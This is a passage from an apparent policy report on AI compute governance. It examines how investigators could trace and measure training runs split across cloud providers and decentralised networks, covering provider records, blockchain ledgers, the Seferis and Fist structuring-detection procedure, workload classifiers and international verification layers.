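The missing records could have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This run used twice that amount, but the investigator would need five of the eight shares to prove that it exceeded the threshold, because four add up to exactly 10²⁵.

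Now suppose that each provider has a probability of 0.3 of keeping a usable record that names the organiser, and that the eight outcomes are independent. The 0.3 is purely illustrative; nobody has measured the true figure. The chance that at least one such record survives is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

and the chance that all eight survive is

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.00007

The chance that five or more of the eight records survive, enough to connect the organiser by name to more than 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 0.06. Splitting therefore hurts the estimate of the run's size far more than the chance of finding one lead to the organiser. If a single provider had hosted the whole run and its record had the same chance of surviving, the investigator would have had a 0.3 chance of learning both the organiser's name and the run's full size. But the organiser of a split run has to keep its name out of eight providers'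 records instead of one.

An investigator doesn't strictly need the organiser's name from every provider to measure the run, because usage records may survive without it and there may be other ways to match them. Even if each provider had a 90% chance of keeping a usable record of its share, the chance of having all eight records would be only 43%. A good lead to the organiser could make up for much of this loss, since the organiser knows the total and an authority may be able to demand it.

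The 94% figure depends on the investigator getting records from all eight providers. With records from only three, the chance of getting at least one name falls to 66%. The figure also depends on providers being at least as likely to identify a small customer as a large one, which may not be true if small accounts get lighter checks. Suppose a provider has a 60% chance of identifying a customer who does the whole run, but only a 10% chance of identifying one who does an eighth of it. Splitting would then slightly reduce the chance of a lead, from 60% to 57%. So splitting could stop helping the investigator, but only if identity checks were much weaker for small customers.

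### When the records aren't independent

The independence assumption matters even more. The next table uses the same run, equal shares and illustrative probability of 0.3, but changes who holds the accounts.

| Arrangement | Largest amount in one company's records (FLOP) | Chance that at least one record names the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Eight providers with unrelated accounts | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 94% |
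| One provider with eight sites | 2 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| One reseller that buys from eight clouds | 2 × 10²⁵, at the reseller | 30%, at the reseller |
| One shell company with accounts at eight clouds | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 30% if all the identity checks succeed or fail together |
| Volunteers who rent from eight providers | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Close to zero |

When one provider owns all the sites, splitting the run takes very little away from its records. The provider can add up the shares itself, and it has only one customer to identify. The 30% is the same as for an undivided run and would probably be higher in practice, because such a large customer is hard to overlook. If the organiser owns the sites, tracing is difficult because no independent company keeps the records, and that would be equally true if all the machines were in one building.

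Buying through a reseller puts the useful records at a different company. Each cloud knows the reseller's name and total use, but that total may include work for many other customers. If the reseller's other customers used three times as much as this run at every cloud, each cloud would see 10²⁵ FLOP under the reseller's name and couldn't tell how much of it belonged to one model. The reseller may have a contract with the organiser and bills for all eight shares, which could be better evidence than the eight clouds' records combined. If it kept no records, or is in a country that won't cooperate, tracing from any of the clouds stops at the reseller.

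Using a shell company makes the organiser harder to identify, but it makes the size of the run easier to establish, because all eight clouds have the same customer name and an investigator who obtains their records can match the accounts and add up the shares. Getting that name from eight clouds instead of one doesn't help identify the organiser. The investigator still has to find out who owns or controls the company, which in banking, as Heim and colleagues note, can involve commissioning intelligence reports. If the clouds' checks differ in quality, one might succeed where the others fail, so the true chance of a lead would be between 30% and 94%. A more patient organiser could set up eight shell companies, one for each cloud, which would also make the accounts harder to match.

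Provider records are least useful for tracing the organiser of a training run when volunteers supply the compute. A cloud provider that rents eight GPUs to a volunteer can keep perfect records for years, but they will name the volunteer rather than the organiser. Checking more providers' records doesn't help if none of them ever had the organiser's name. A volunteer who uses a machine at home has no compute provider, so there are no provider records to check.

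The volunteers may know more. Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-1 publicly, so any contributor could have said who was running it. People recruited by an anonymous organiser through a payment network might know only the software they ran and the account that paid them. Most would know the same few facts, so questioning a hundred of them might reveal little more than questioning one.

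## The records that coordination creates

Splitting a run scatters the providers' records, but it also creates records that a run on one cluster doesn't need. Machines with different owners have to find each other, obtain the current weights and exchange updates. If the owners are strangers, somebody also has to check their work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes how the need for coordination arose on Bittensor, the blockchain network that Covenant-72B later used. In 2024, participants in one Bittensor project each trained a whole model and competed for rewards, so the project mainly had to rank the results. When the company Macrocosmos redesigned the project so that participants would train one model together, the company had to orchestrate their work.

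| Need | What a split run adds | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting machines and assigning work | A program that invites machines, gives them tasks and drops those that fail | Machine IDs, internet addresses, hardware, times of arrival and departure |
| Sharing updates and saved weights | Common storage, relay servers or direct transfers | Files, with their sizes, dates and owners' accounts |
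| Checking contributors | Scores or proofs for each piece of work | Who submitted what, and whether the system accepted it |
| Paying contributors | Transfers of money or tokens | Amounts, dates and accounts |
| Keeping replicas together | Repeated exchanges between sites | Volumes, times and endpoints of traffic |

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation, which help to predict who holds these records. If all updates pass through one server (algorithmic centralisation), its operator can see how much work arrived and when, which helps to establish the run's size. If one organisation assigns work and monitors the machines (operational centralisation), it has a list of participants and is often the organiser of the run. But a coordinating program can discard this information within seconds of using it, so a central program doesn't guarantee a lasting record.

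### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's software coordinated the INTELLECT-1 run using a master key-value store, a small shared database that tracked which machines were present. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. A log of these signals would show almost to the second when each machine joined and left. Jaghouar and colleagues published a chart of the number of active machines, so Prime Intellect kept at least a summary, but they give no retention period for the underlying data.

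Even a complete log would give only a rough estimate of the run's size. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, the machines trained for about 25 of the run's 42 days. Exchanges, pauses for new machines and restarts presumably took up much of the rest. Assuming that the machines trained for all 42 days would overstate the computation by about 70%.

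No storage company held a full set of updates, because the machines averaged them in a ring and copied saved weights directly from each other. But all the machines belonged to one virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that runs over the internet, provided by Tailscale. Encryption should have kept Tailscale from reading the updates, but Tailscale presumably had records of the account that set up the network and the machines that joined. These could be more useful than any single cloud provider's records, because they would cover every machine and Tailscale, rather than the organiser, would hold them.

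Each cloud provider may also have seen more of the run than its own share. A background process continuously measured the speed of the links between machines to find the fastest ring, so each machine probably contacted many others besides its two neighbours. But where Tailscale carried the traffic over its own infrastructure, a provider's logs might show only Tailscale's address.

The most visible record is the list of contributors in the technical report. It has 26 names, although the run had 30 contributors. A few names belong to companies, such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, but most are screen names. Prime Intellect approved these contributors and may know who they are, but a reader of the list often can't tell. The contributors donated time on their machines, so there may be no payments to trace either.

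### Covenant-72B

Every participant's updates in the Covenant-72B run went through one company, Cloudflare, which sells online storage and network services. Lidin and colleagues explain that each participant uploaded updates to its own Cloudflare storage bucket and supplied the credentials to read it. Participants downloaded the updates that the validator program selected and combined them on their own machines, so the algorithm wasn't quite centralised, but it matters more to an investigator that one company stored all the updates.

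Participants sent one in 64 entries of each update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so an update for 72 billion parameters came to about 2 gigabytes. With 20 accepted updates, each participant had to download about 37 gigabytes from the others every round. That would take ten minutes at the reported limit of 500 Mbps, but the reported time is 70 seconds, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. A limit of 500 megabytes per second would fit the reported time much better.

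A participant's cloud provider would therefore see large transfers to and from Cloudflare about every 21 minutes, but not the addresses of the other participants. Many ordinary customers use Cloudflare, so seeing its address reveals little. Cloudflare might be able to see which accounts owned the buckets, when files were uploaded and which addresses downloaded them. Using shared storage moved much of the evidence from the compute providers to a company that supplied none of the training hardware.

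The accepted updates would be unusually strong evidence if anyone saved them all. Each new version of the weights depends only on the previous version, the accepted updates and a few published settings, so an investigator could start from the original weights, apply the updates in order and check whether the result matched the released model. A match would show that all the updates belonged to the same run, which separate cloud bills can't do. The investigator could also use the settings to estimate the run's total compute, because each accepted update represents about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula.

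But the updates may not last. Participants controlled their own buckets, and Lidin and colleagues don't mention any duty to keep old files. At about 24 submissions per round for some 5,500 rounds, the complete set would occupy roughly 260 terabytes, so participants who had to pay for storage would have good reason to delete updates once the next round began.

The blockchain entries are much smaller. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy, which makes old entries hard to change. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the scoring system, called Gauntlet, which they first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants in that run posted the keys for reading their buckets on the blockchain, and the scoring worked as follows:

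1. A validator measures the model's loss on a small random sample of text.
2. It applies one participant's update and measures the loss again. The more the loss falls, the better the score.
3. It repeats the test on text that the system had assigned to that participant. An honest update should help more with the assigned text than with random text, while a copied update should show no such difference.
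4. It combines these results with earlier rankings and posts a score on the blockchain, which determines the participant's payment.

These entries are good evidence that a run took place and when, but payments are a poor measure of how much computation each participant contributed. Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing the reward, to encourage people to register one strong participant instead of several weak ones. If scores rose in proportion to GPUs and the lowest score were zero, a participant with ten GPUs would earn 100 times as much as a participant with one. An investigator who read the payments as shares of the work would greatly overestimate how much the largest contributors did.

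### Psyche

Nous Research put Psyche's coordinator on the public blockchain Solana as a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain instead of on a company's server. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the contract stores a list of participants and information about the run. It also moves the run from one stage to the next and supplies the random numbers that decide who trains on which data and who acts as a witness. The run's operation is still centralised, since every participant depends on the same contract.

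According to the *solana executive overview* by Helius, a company that sells Solana services, the only way to change anything stored on Solana is to send a transaction signed with the user's private key. The blockchain's history should therefore contain a signed transaction for each change to the participant list. Participants in the Consilience run also needed approval, so Nous Research may have had a separate list with more information about them.

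Participants send the updates to each other off the blockchain, using networking software called Iroh, which identifies each machine by a key it generates itself. About 90% of connections are direct, and relay servers carry the rest. A participant's cloud provider can still see the internet addresses at the other end of direct connections, but the keys don't contain those addresses.

Witnesses use a compact record called a Bloom filter to tell the contract which updates they have received. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each update, several formulas pick positions in the row, and the software sets the bits there to 1. An investigator who already has an update can later apply the same formulas to check whether it was part of the run. If any of the bits at its positions is still 0, the witness didn't record the update, and if all of them are 1, the witness probably did.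 The investigator can't recover missing updates from the filter.

The witness reports show that participants shared results, but not that they trained correctly. Nous Research has tested software that compares the results of two machines doing the same work, but still calls practical verification an open problem. Rounding differs slightly between machines, so even honest results don't match exactly. A strict test would therefore reject honest participants, but loosening it would let an attacker influence the model gradually.

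Saved weights can provide a more useful record. After each stage of perhaps 500 steps, some participants upload the model to Hugging Face and send its web address to the contract. Together, the ledger and the uploads could show how the model changed over time. But new participants can also copy the weights directly from others, so Psyche could work without these uploads.

A ledger may also cover only part of the computation behind a model. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it planned to train its Hermes 4 model on the network, starting from a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model. Psyche's records would cover only the extra training, not ByteDance's original run.

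| Record | Who holds it | Public? | How long it lasts | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INTELLECT-1** | | | | |
| Contributor list | Prime Intellect | Yes | As long as the report stays online | Who supplied machines |
| Signals from machines | Presumably Prime Intellect | Only as a chart | Not published | Whether the run took place; its rough size |
| VPN account and members | Tailscale and the account holder | No | Not published | Who directed it |
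| **Covenant-72B** | | | | |
| Registrations, scores and payments | Computers on the Bittensor network | Yes | As long as someone keeps the blockchain's history | Whether it took place |
| Updates | Participants, in storage at Cloudflare | To anyone with the reading keys | Until the participant deletes them | Whether it took place; its size |
| Storage accounts | Cloudflare | No | Not published | Who took part |
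| **Psyche** | | | | |
| Participant list and witness reports | Computers on the Solana network | Yes | As long as someone keeps the blockchain's history | Whether it took place |
| Saved weights | Hugging Face or participants | If the uploader allows it | Until someone deletes them | Whether it took place; its size, if the settings are known |
| Updates | Participants | No | Not published | Whether it took place; its size |

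### Proofs that a machine did the work

Prime Intellect could check contributors more precisely in the INTELLECT-2 run, because they only generated answers. Its method, TOPLOC, relies on the fact that checking an answer is much faster than writing one:

1. As the model writes, the contributor's machine records a short fingerprint of the model's internal results for every 32 tokens.
2. The contributor uploads the answers with their fingerprints.
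3. A validator runs the finished text through the same weights. It can process many tokens at once because the text already exists, so this is up to 100 times faster than generating it.
4. The validator compares its own results with the fingerprints. It allows for small differences between GPUs, but a different model or lower numerical precision produces a mismatch.

The fingerprints take up only 258 bytes per 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that, in its tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the precision, with no false alarms. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, creating the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1%. Validators checked random samples of the contributors' work, usually within a minute, and the system penalised and removed contributors whose work failed.

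These proofs could help establish a run's size. Generating 32 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so the number of valid proofs gives a minimum for the computation spent on answers. Reserved processor-hours give only a maximum. But the proofs don't cover the computation the central cluster uses to update the weights.

To check the proof for each answer, an investigator would also need the exact weights that produced that answer. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the five latest versions, which cover two or three hours of the run at roughly half an hour per round. Unless Prime Intellect saved the other versions elsewhere, nobody could repeat most of the checks later.

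INTELLECT-2 also had a database of contributors' internet addresses and hardware, which only authorised parts of the system could read. The main coordinating program recorded signals from active machines, but these entries expired automatically. Contributors reached Prime Intellect's services through Cloudflare, so Cloudflare may have records of this run as well as of Covenant-72B's. An investigator of open training runs might therefore do well to ask Cloudflare before approaching dozens of cloud providers.

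### Whether public ledgers make a run easier to trace

Unlike with providers' records, an investigator can read a public ledger without knowing which company to ask, and a participant can't remove old entries after 30 or 90 days. Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain to count Covenant-72B's participants. An investigator could also use dated entries to work out when a run was active, and so which cloud logs to request before they expire.

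But a ledger identifies keys, not the people who hold them, as the uncertain count of Covenant-72B's participants shows. The Gauntlet paper emphasises that anyone could join its run "without needing approval, coordination, or identification". Finding the person behind a key usually requires records from an outside company. For example, Cloudflare might be able to connect a storage bucket to a paying customer, and a cryptocurrency exchange that checks its customers' identities might know who sold the tokens from a particular account.

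Even then, the investigator has found a contributor, who may not be the organiser. INTELLECT-2's ledger records the owner of a run only as a cryptographic address. The public knows that Prime Intellect directed the run because the company announced it.

It can also be unclear who controls the ledger. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. In *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, Covenant AI claims that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still has authority over the network and accuses him of suspending emissions, the new tokens that fund projects there. Steeves replied that he can't suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The dispute matters to an investigator who wants to know whether anyone could cut off a run's payments. But control over payments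 wouldn't make Steeves the organiser of Covenant-72B, even though he co-wrote the Gauntlet paper.

The larger problem is that these ledgers come from organisers who wanted strangers to join. Public scores and automatic payments help persuade people to lend machines to a company they don't know. An organiser who rents from eight clouds can just pay the bills, without a public ledger, tokens or proofs of work. That organiser still has to track its machines and exchange updates, but it could do both on a rented machine and delete everything afterwards. Public ledgers therefore help most in tracing runs that their organisers have already announced.

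### Runs without a coordinator

In a fully peer-to-peer run, the participants would assign and check the work themselves. Kryś and colleagues had found no such run by July 2025. Prime Intellect planned to replace INTELLECT-2's coordinating program with a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' machines. Parts of such a system have existed since at least 2024, when *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source version of DiLoCo, used a decentralised training library called Hivemind to train a model across four countries.

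The best-documented runs of 2026, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, still had central parts. In September 2026, Pluralis tested direct transfers between machines, which remove a central record of that traffic. A run that uses direct transfers isn't necessarily fully peer-to-peer, because machines may still need a central program's permission to join. Someone may be using a fully peer-to-peer design privately, and would have little reason to publish it.

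A fully peer-to-peer run would have no central list of machines, coordinator's logs or common store of updates, but it could make participants more visible to one another. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against passing weights directly between INTELLECT-2's contributors partly because contributors would have been able to see one another's internet addresses. An investigator who joined an open peer-to-peer run could collect those addresses while it was active and ask the providers behind them to preserve their logs. The directory shared among the machines would disappear as they disconnected after the run, unless a participant had saved a copy.

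## Putting the records of several providers together

An investigator who can't get a coordinator's records has to combine whatever the providers hold. The organiser may have divided the run to make that difficult. Dividing or altering jobs to avoid a reporting duty is called compute structuring, a term taken from banking, where money launderers split large payments to keep each one below the reporting limit.

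In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that authorities could catch most compute structuring. They propose a procedure for combining providers' records and describe when it would fail. They haven't tried it on real or simulated records, so their case depends heavily on its assumptions.

### What the proposal assumes

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

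1. Few providers. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
2. Usable measurements. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and processor use without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Known customers. Providers check identities, so they know which customer runs which job.
4. Shared reports. Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body. They can use codes in place of customers' names.
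5. Developers in a hurry. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and usually takes about 100 days.

The last assumption also defines success. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if hiding a training run made it take at least three years, because the model would be out of date when it was finished. They don't expect to make secret training impossible.

### How the procedure works

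The provider first sorts its jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise it compares three measurements with set thresholds: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. The provider classifies the job as training if it reaches all three thresholds, as potentially training if it reaches one or two, and as something else if it reaches none.

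Seferis and Fist suggest a low threshold for total operations because they prefer false alarms to missed runs. If the law requires reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest sorting jobs with a threshold of 10²⁴, so that pieces of a larger run are still included in the calculation. They also argue that a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the computation, speed and bandwidth that training needs.

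The next stage looks for jobs that may belong together:

1. Collect all of one customer's possible training jobs within a given period.
2. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another. Flag the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the combined duration exceeds a speed limit.
3. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Add up their operations and apply the same two tests.
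4. Do the same for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.
5. Repeat for every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its last.

Suppose a customer trains a model in four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each lasting 30 days. No single job reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the customer fails the test of total operations.

With the speed limit, the provider would catch this customer much earlier. Seferis and Fist set the limit so that a run at that speed would need three to four years to reach the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the limit is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 4,000 to 5,000 Nvidia H100s by Heim and colleagues' estimate of what such a run needs. Each of the four jobs runs at more than ten times that speed, so the provider could flag the first one before there were any others to add to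 it. This is why Seferis and Fist say that splitting a run into consecutive jobs makes no difference.

The speed limit can also catch parallel jobs. For the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 400 to 500 H100s. In the earlier example of a run divided among eight providers, each provider hosts 1,500 H100s, so each could flag its share without information from the others.

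But the same limit would flag many customers who had done nothing wrong. The main Apertus run proceeded at about eight times this limit, although its total stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. Seferis and Fist assume that inspections would be affordable because few companies can finance a leading model. This assumption is reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less so for one low enough to cover a university project.

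### Where its authors expect it to fail

Seferis and Fist identify parallel training with almost no exchange of data as the main failure case. If developers could train the parts of a leading model independently and combine them at the end, the test for data exchange would not detect the connection. Researchers have tried this only with much smaller models. Detection would be even harder if each part could also be small, because a hundred jobs each doing a hundredth of the work attract less attention than ten each doing a tenth.

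Seferis and Fist considered DiLoCo and gave three reasons why it was unlikely to defeat the procedure. First, a leading model is so large that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be noticeable. Second, the exchanges happen at regular intervals, which makes a recognisable pattern. Third, the experiments they knew of used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models.

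Better training methods are a problem that develops more slowly. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The procedure would still work with lower thresholds, but it would flag more customers.

They also mention the danger of someone removing the safeguards from a published model. This can take very little computation, so a search for large runs could miss it. For the other problems, they recommend that governments follow the research closely and adjust the thresholds. If training with almost no communication became practical, they think the processors themselves might have to certify what they had run.

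### How well the assumptions hold

#### The number of providers

The market for computing power is broader than the first assumption suggests. Copenhagen Economics' *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025) found many providers, several of them fast-growing newcomers, and buyers who used more than one. But it warned that competition might differ between pretraining and less demanding work, so fewer than ten companies may still be able to host a leading model's entire training run.

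Putting the records together is difficult because the organiser of a split run needs each host for only a share of the work, which many more companies can supply. Rahman (2026) modelled such runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that clusters below the registration sizes proposed so far could together cross present compute thresholds, though the cost rises steeply for larger runs.

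The number of providers matters for sharing reports, although Seferis and Fist say that the exact number doesn't matter much. Nine providers that exchange reports in pairs need 36 arrangements, while 100 need 4,950. With a central body, 100 providers would need only 100 arrangements, but the body would have to know about every small host. Neither method covers volunteers who use their own machines.

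#### The measurements

The assumption about measurements is the safest, because providers already collect most of the information. But the procedure may require keeping it for 18 months, which is longer than Google Cloud or AWS keeps its standard logs.

The list of jobs that Seferis and Fist use as input to the procedure also covers only those that are running or waiting to run. If the provider kept no record of a job after it ended, it could never add up the operations in a run divided into consecutive jobs. Keeping a short summary of every large job would solve both problems. The summary would need only the customer's code, start and end times, total operations, and the volume and destinations of its traffic.

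#### The customers' identities

Seferis and Fist treat customer identification as largely in place because providers collect names, billing addresses and card details, but providers can collect a name without verifying it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a June 2026 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The commentary supports requiring American cloud providers to verify their users and report them to federal authorities, as both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed.

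Unverified names are a serious problem for the procedure because it examines one customer at a time. If an organiser has accounts in two names, nobody adds together the jobs from both accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting from the more cautious assumption that one party could be coordinating all of a cloud's customers.

An authority could follow that advice by applying the data-exchange test to every pair of large jobs, whoever's name is on the accounts. With 2,000 such jobs, there would be about two million pairs, which a computer could easily compare. Getting every provider's traffic records into one place would be harder. Consecutive jobs don't run at the same time, so they would need a different test, which might look for a transfer of saved weights from one provider to the next.

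#### Shared reporting

Shared reporting is the assumption furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist themselves describe it as only partially implemented. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post about measuring training runs, notes that legal compute thresholds currently depend entirely on developers' self-reporting. An organiser who is structuring a run does not intend to report it honestly.

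Heim and colleagues expect commercial secrecy and competition law to make providers reluctant to share customer data, so they call for a system that lets providers compare records without revealing customers' private information to one another. *Compute Monitoring*, a law-journal article, examines constitutional limits on monitoring in the United States.

Using codes instead of names, as Seferis and Fist suggest, helps only if every provider gives the same customer the same code. Providers could do this by all applying the same secret formula to the customer's verified company registration number. A central body could then match the codes and add up the jobs without seeing any names. But two subsidiaries with separate registration numbers would get two codes, so somebody would still need to find out who owned them.

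If the codes worked, the procedure could add up the shares of the eight-provider run even without the speed limit. If the sorting threshold were 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the European one, each provider's share, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be 25 times the threshold. But 60 H100s can do 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, so the central body would also receive reports about many fairly ordinary customers.

#### The hurry

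The assumption that developers are in a hurry seems sound for now. Hardware, training methods and budgets keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who has been training slowly for years. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

At recent rates, each year hardware becomes 1.37 times as cost-effective, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on leading models grows 3.5-fold. The equivalent continuous growth rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which give a limit of about 0.38 years, or four and a half months. That is much shorter than the 18 months Seferis and Fist allow.

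Strict regulation could weaken the assumption by slowing the competition. In Rahman's scenario of an international agreement that sharply slows AI progress, the limit rises to about two years. That is longer than 18 months but still shorter than the three years that Seferis and Fist consider long enough to make secret training pointless.

### When exchanges are rare and small

To test whether parallel jobs are connected, an authority needs a threshold for how much data they exchange. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. The published runs roughly show how large a safety margin this leaves. The table assumes 16 bits per parameter for conventional training and a participant who stayed for the whole run.

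| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Model size × number of training steps | 1,900 terabytes | 24,000 terabytes |
| Data one participant would have uploaded | 9–19 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Reduction | 100 to 200 times | 2,200 times |

If an authority lowered the first row by a factor of 1,000, the threshold for INTELLECT-1 would be 1.9 terabytes, and its participants would have exceeded it several times over. The threshold for Covenant-72B would be 24 terabytes, more than twice what a participant uploaded. Better compression between 2024 and 2026 therefore eliminated a thousandfold safety margin.

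If the authority lowered the threshold for Covenant-72B by another factor of ten, to 2.4 terabytes, some ordinary customers could exceed it too. A full saved copy of a 72-billion-parameter model, with its two AdamW averages, takes up about 0.86 terabytes at 32 bits per number. A customer who sent three such copies to another site during an 80-day run would exceed the threshold. Seferis and Fist argue that training jobs shouldn't normally exchange any data with the outside world, but backups are a common exception.

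A more basic problem is that two jobs in the same run may never contact each other directly. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, exchanged updates through Cloudflare. To find the connection, a reporting system for compute providers would also have to include storage companies like Cloudflare.

The argument about scale has held up better. Covenant-72B has 72 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments that Seferis and Fist considered, but it used only about a thousandth of the computation that Grok 4 did. Their reasoning is therefore still fairly convincing for the largest runs, where each provider's share would be a big job, but it is weaker for runs the size of Covenant-72B.

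Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful that detection would work in practice. They think providers might find parallel jobs by monitoring how much data a site exchanges and with which internet addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They also judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly given the risk.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless refer readers to Seferis and Fist for concrete proposals, and they are unsure how often organisers will attempt parallel structuring. The two papers disagree partly because Seferis and Fist ask whether detection would be technically possible if providers and governments cooperated, while Kryś and colleagues ask whether that cooperation will happen in time.

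### Recognising a training job

The procedure can't add up jobs that providers don't recognise as possible training. Rahman and Tajdari raise this problem with Seferis and Fist's proposal, noting that it depends on every host being able to classify the work on its own machines.

Their classifier is more precise than the three thresholds. It is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether a job is training. Average power and processor use show whether a job works the GPU as hard as training would. Changes over time, such as regular cycles, help distinguish training from other heavy work. On the runs held back for testing, the classifier found 98.9% of the training jobs, and 97.4% of the jobs it flagged were training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of measurements as with 30.

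About 62% of the runs in the study were training, so a provider with a smaller share of training jobs shouldn't expect 97.4% of its alarms to be correct. If training made up only 5% of its jobs and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 37% of its alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be a problem if the alarms went straight to a regulator.

Unfamiliar hardware can also cause errors. Rahman and Tajdari found that the classifier was consistently more than 90% accurate when trained on one model of data-centre GPU and tested on another, but often less than 50% accurate when trained on consumer GPUs and tested on data-centre models. A small host with unusual equipment might therefore need a classifier trained on similar machines.

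Earlier work gave similar results. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used power and network measurements for the cluster, along with processor and memory use on individual machines. Seferis and Fist caution that public datasets of this kind don't represent the training of leading models.

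Measuring a whole facility's power use is less intrusive but requires more complex analysis. The frequency of the training steps drifts as machines slow down or change temperature, so a search for one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar that follows a drifting frequency over time. In their simulated facility, one main job made up 90% of the peak AI load, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The method needs at least two power readings per second.

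*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against using numerical precision to tell training from inference, because developers also train large models with low-precision numbers. Monitoring whether the weights in memory keep changing would be more direct, since training changes them and inference doesn't. The same paper rates this method as moderately feasible and estimates that it needs less than three years of development.

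None of these tests covered a training run split between distant sites. Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used eight GPUs in one machine, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single facility. Either method should still recognise a single DiLoCo replica, but both studies found that accuracy falls when the operator knows about the monitoring and tries to defeat it.

For ordinary jobs, then, classification errors are unlikely to stop investigators from reconstructing a split run. If eight providers each had a 98.9% chance of recognising their share, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 92% chance that all eight would succeed. There would be an almost 100% chance that at least five would, which is enough to prove that the run in the earlier example used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers that don't run a classifier, or don't report its results, would reduce these chances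 far more than the classifier's occasional errors would.

### Evidence that doesn't come from providers

Providers may be unable or unwilling to supply complete records, particularly if they or their government are helping to hide a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, considers how states could check one another's compliance in such cases. It separates the problem of accounting for all the computing at known data centres from the problem of making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of AI chips. A run split across providers could involve both problems.

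They propose six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
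| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use give an expected total, which declared work must match | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without detection |
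| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Other countries find the results hard to verify |

The hardware layers are useful only at sites inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around these layers until there has been substantial further research. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation and can help find hidden sites. But the whole scheme is for operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run of Covenant-72B's size could be too small for it.

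#### Chip sales and registries

Chip logs might eventually show which jobs at different providers are connected, which the providers' own records often don't. In basic DiLoCo, all replicas have identical weights immediately after each synchronisation. If chips at two sites logged a short fingerprint of their weights at that moment, a match would be strong evidence that they were training the same model, even if the accounts had different names. No existing tool does this, and the method would need changes for the streaming version of DiLoCo, in which the replicas' weights never match completely.

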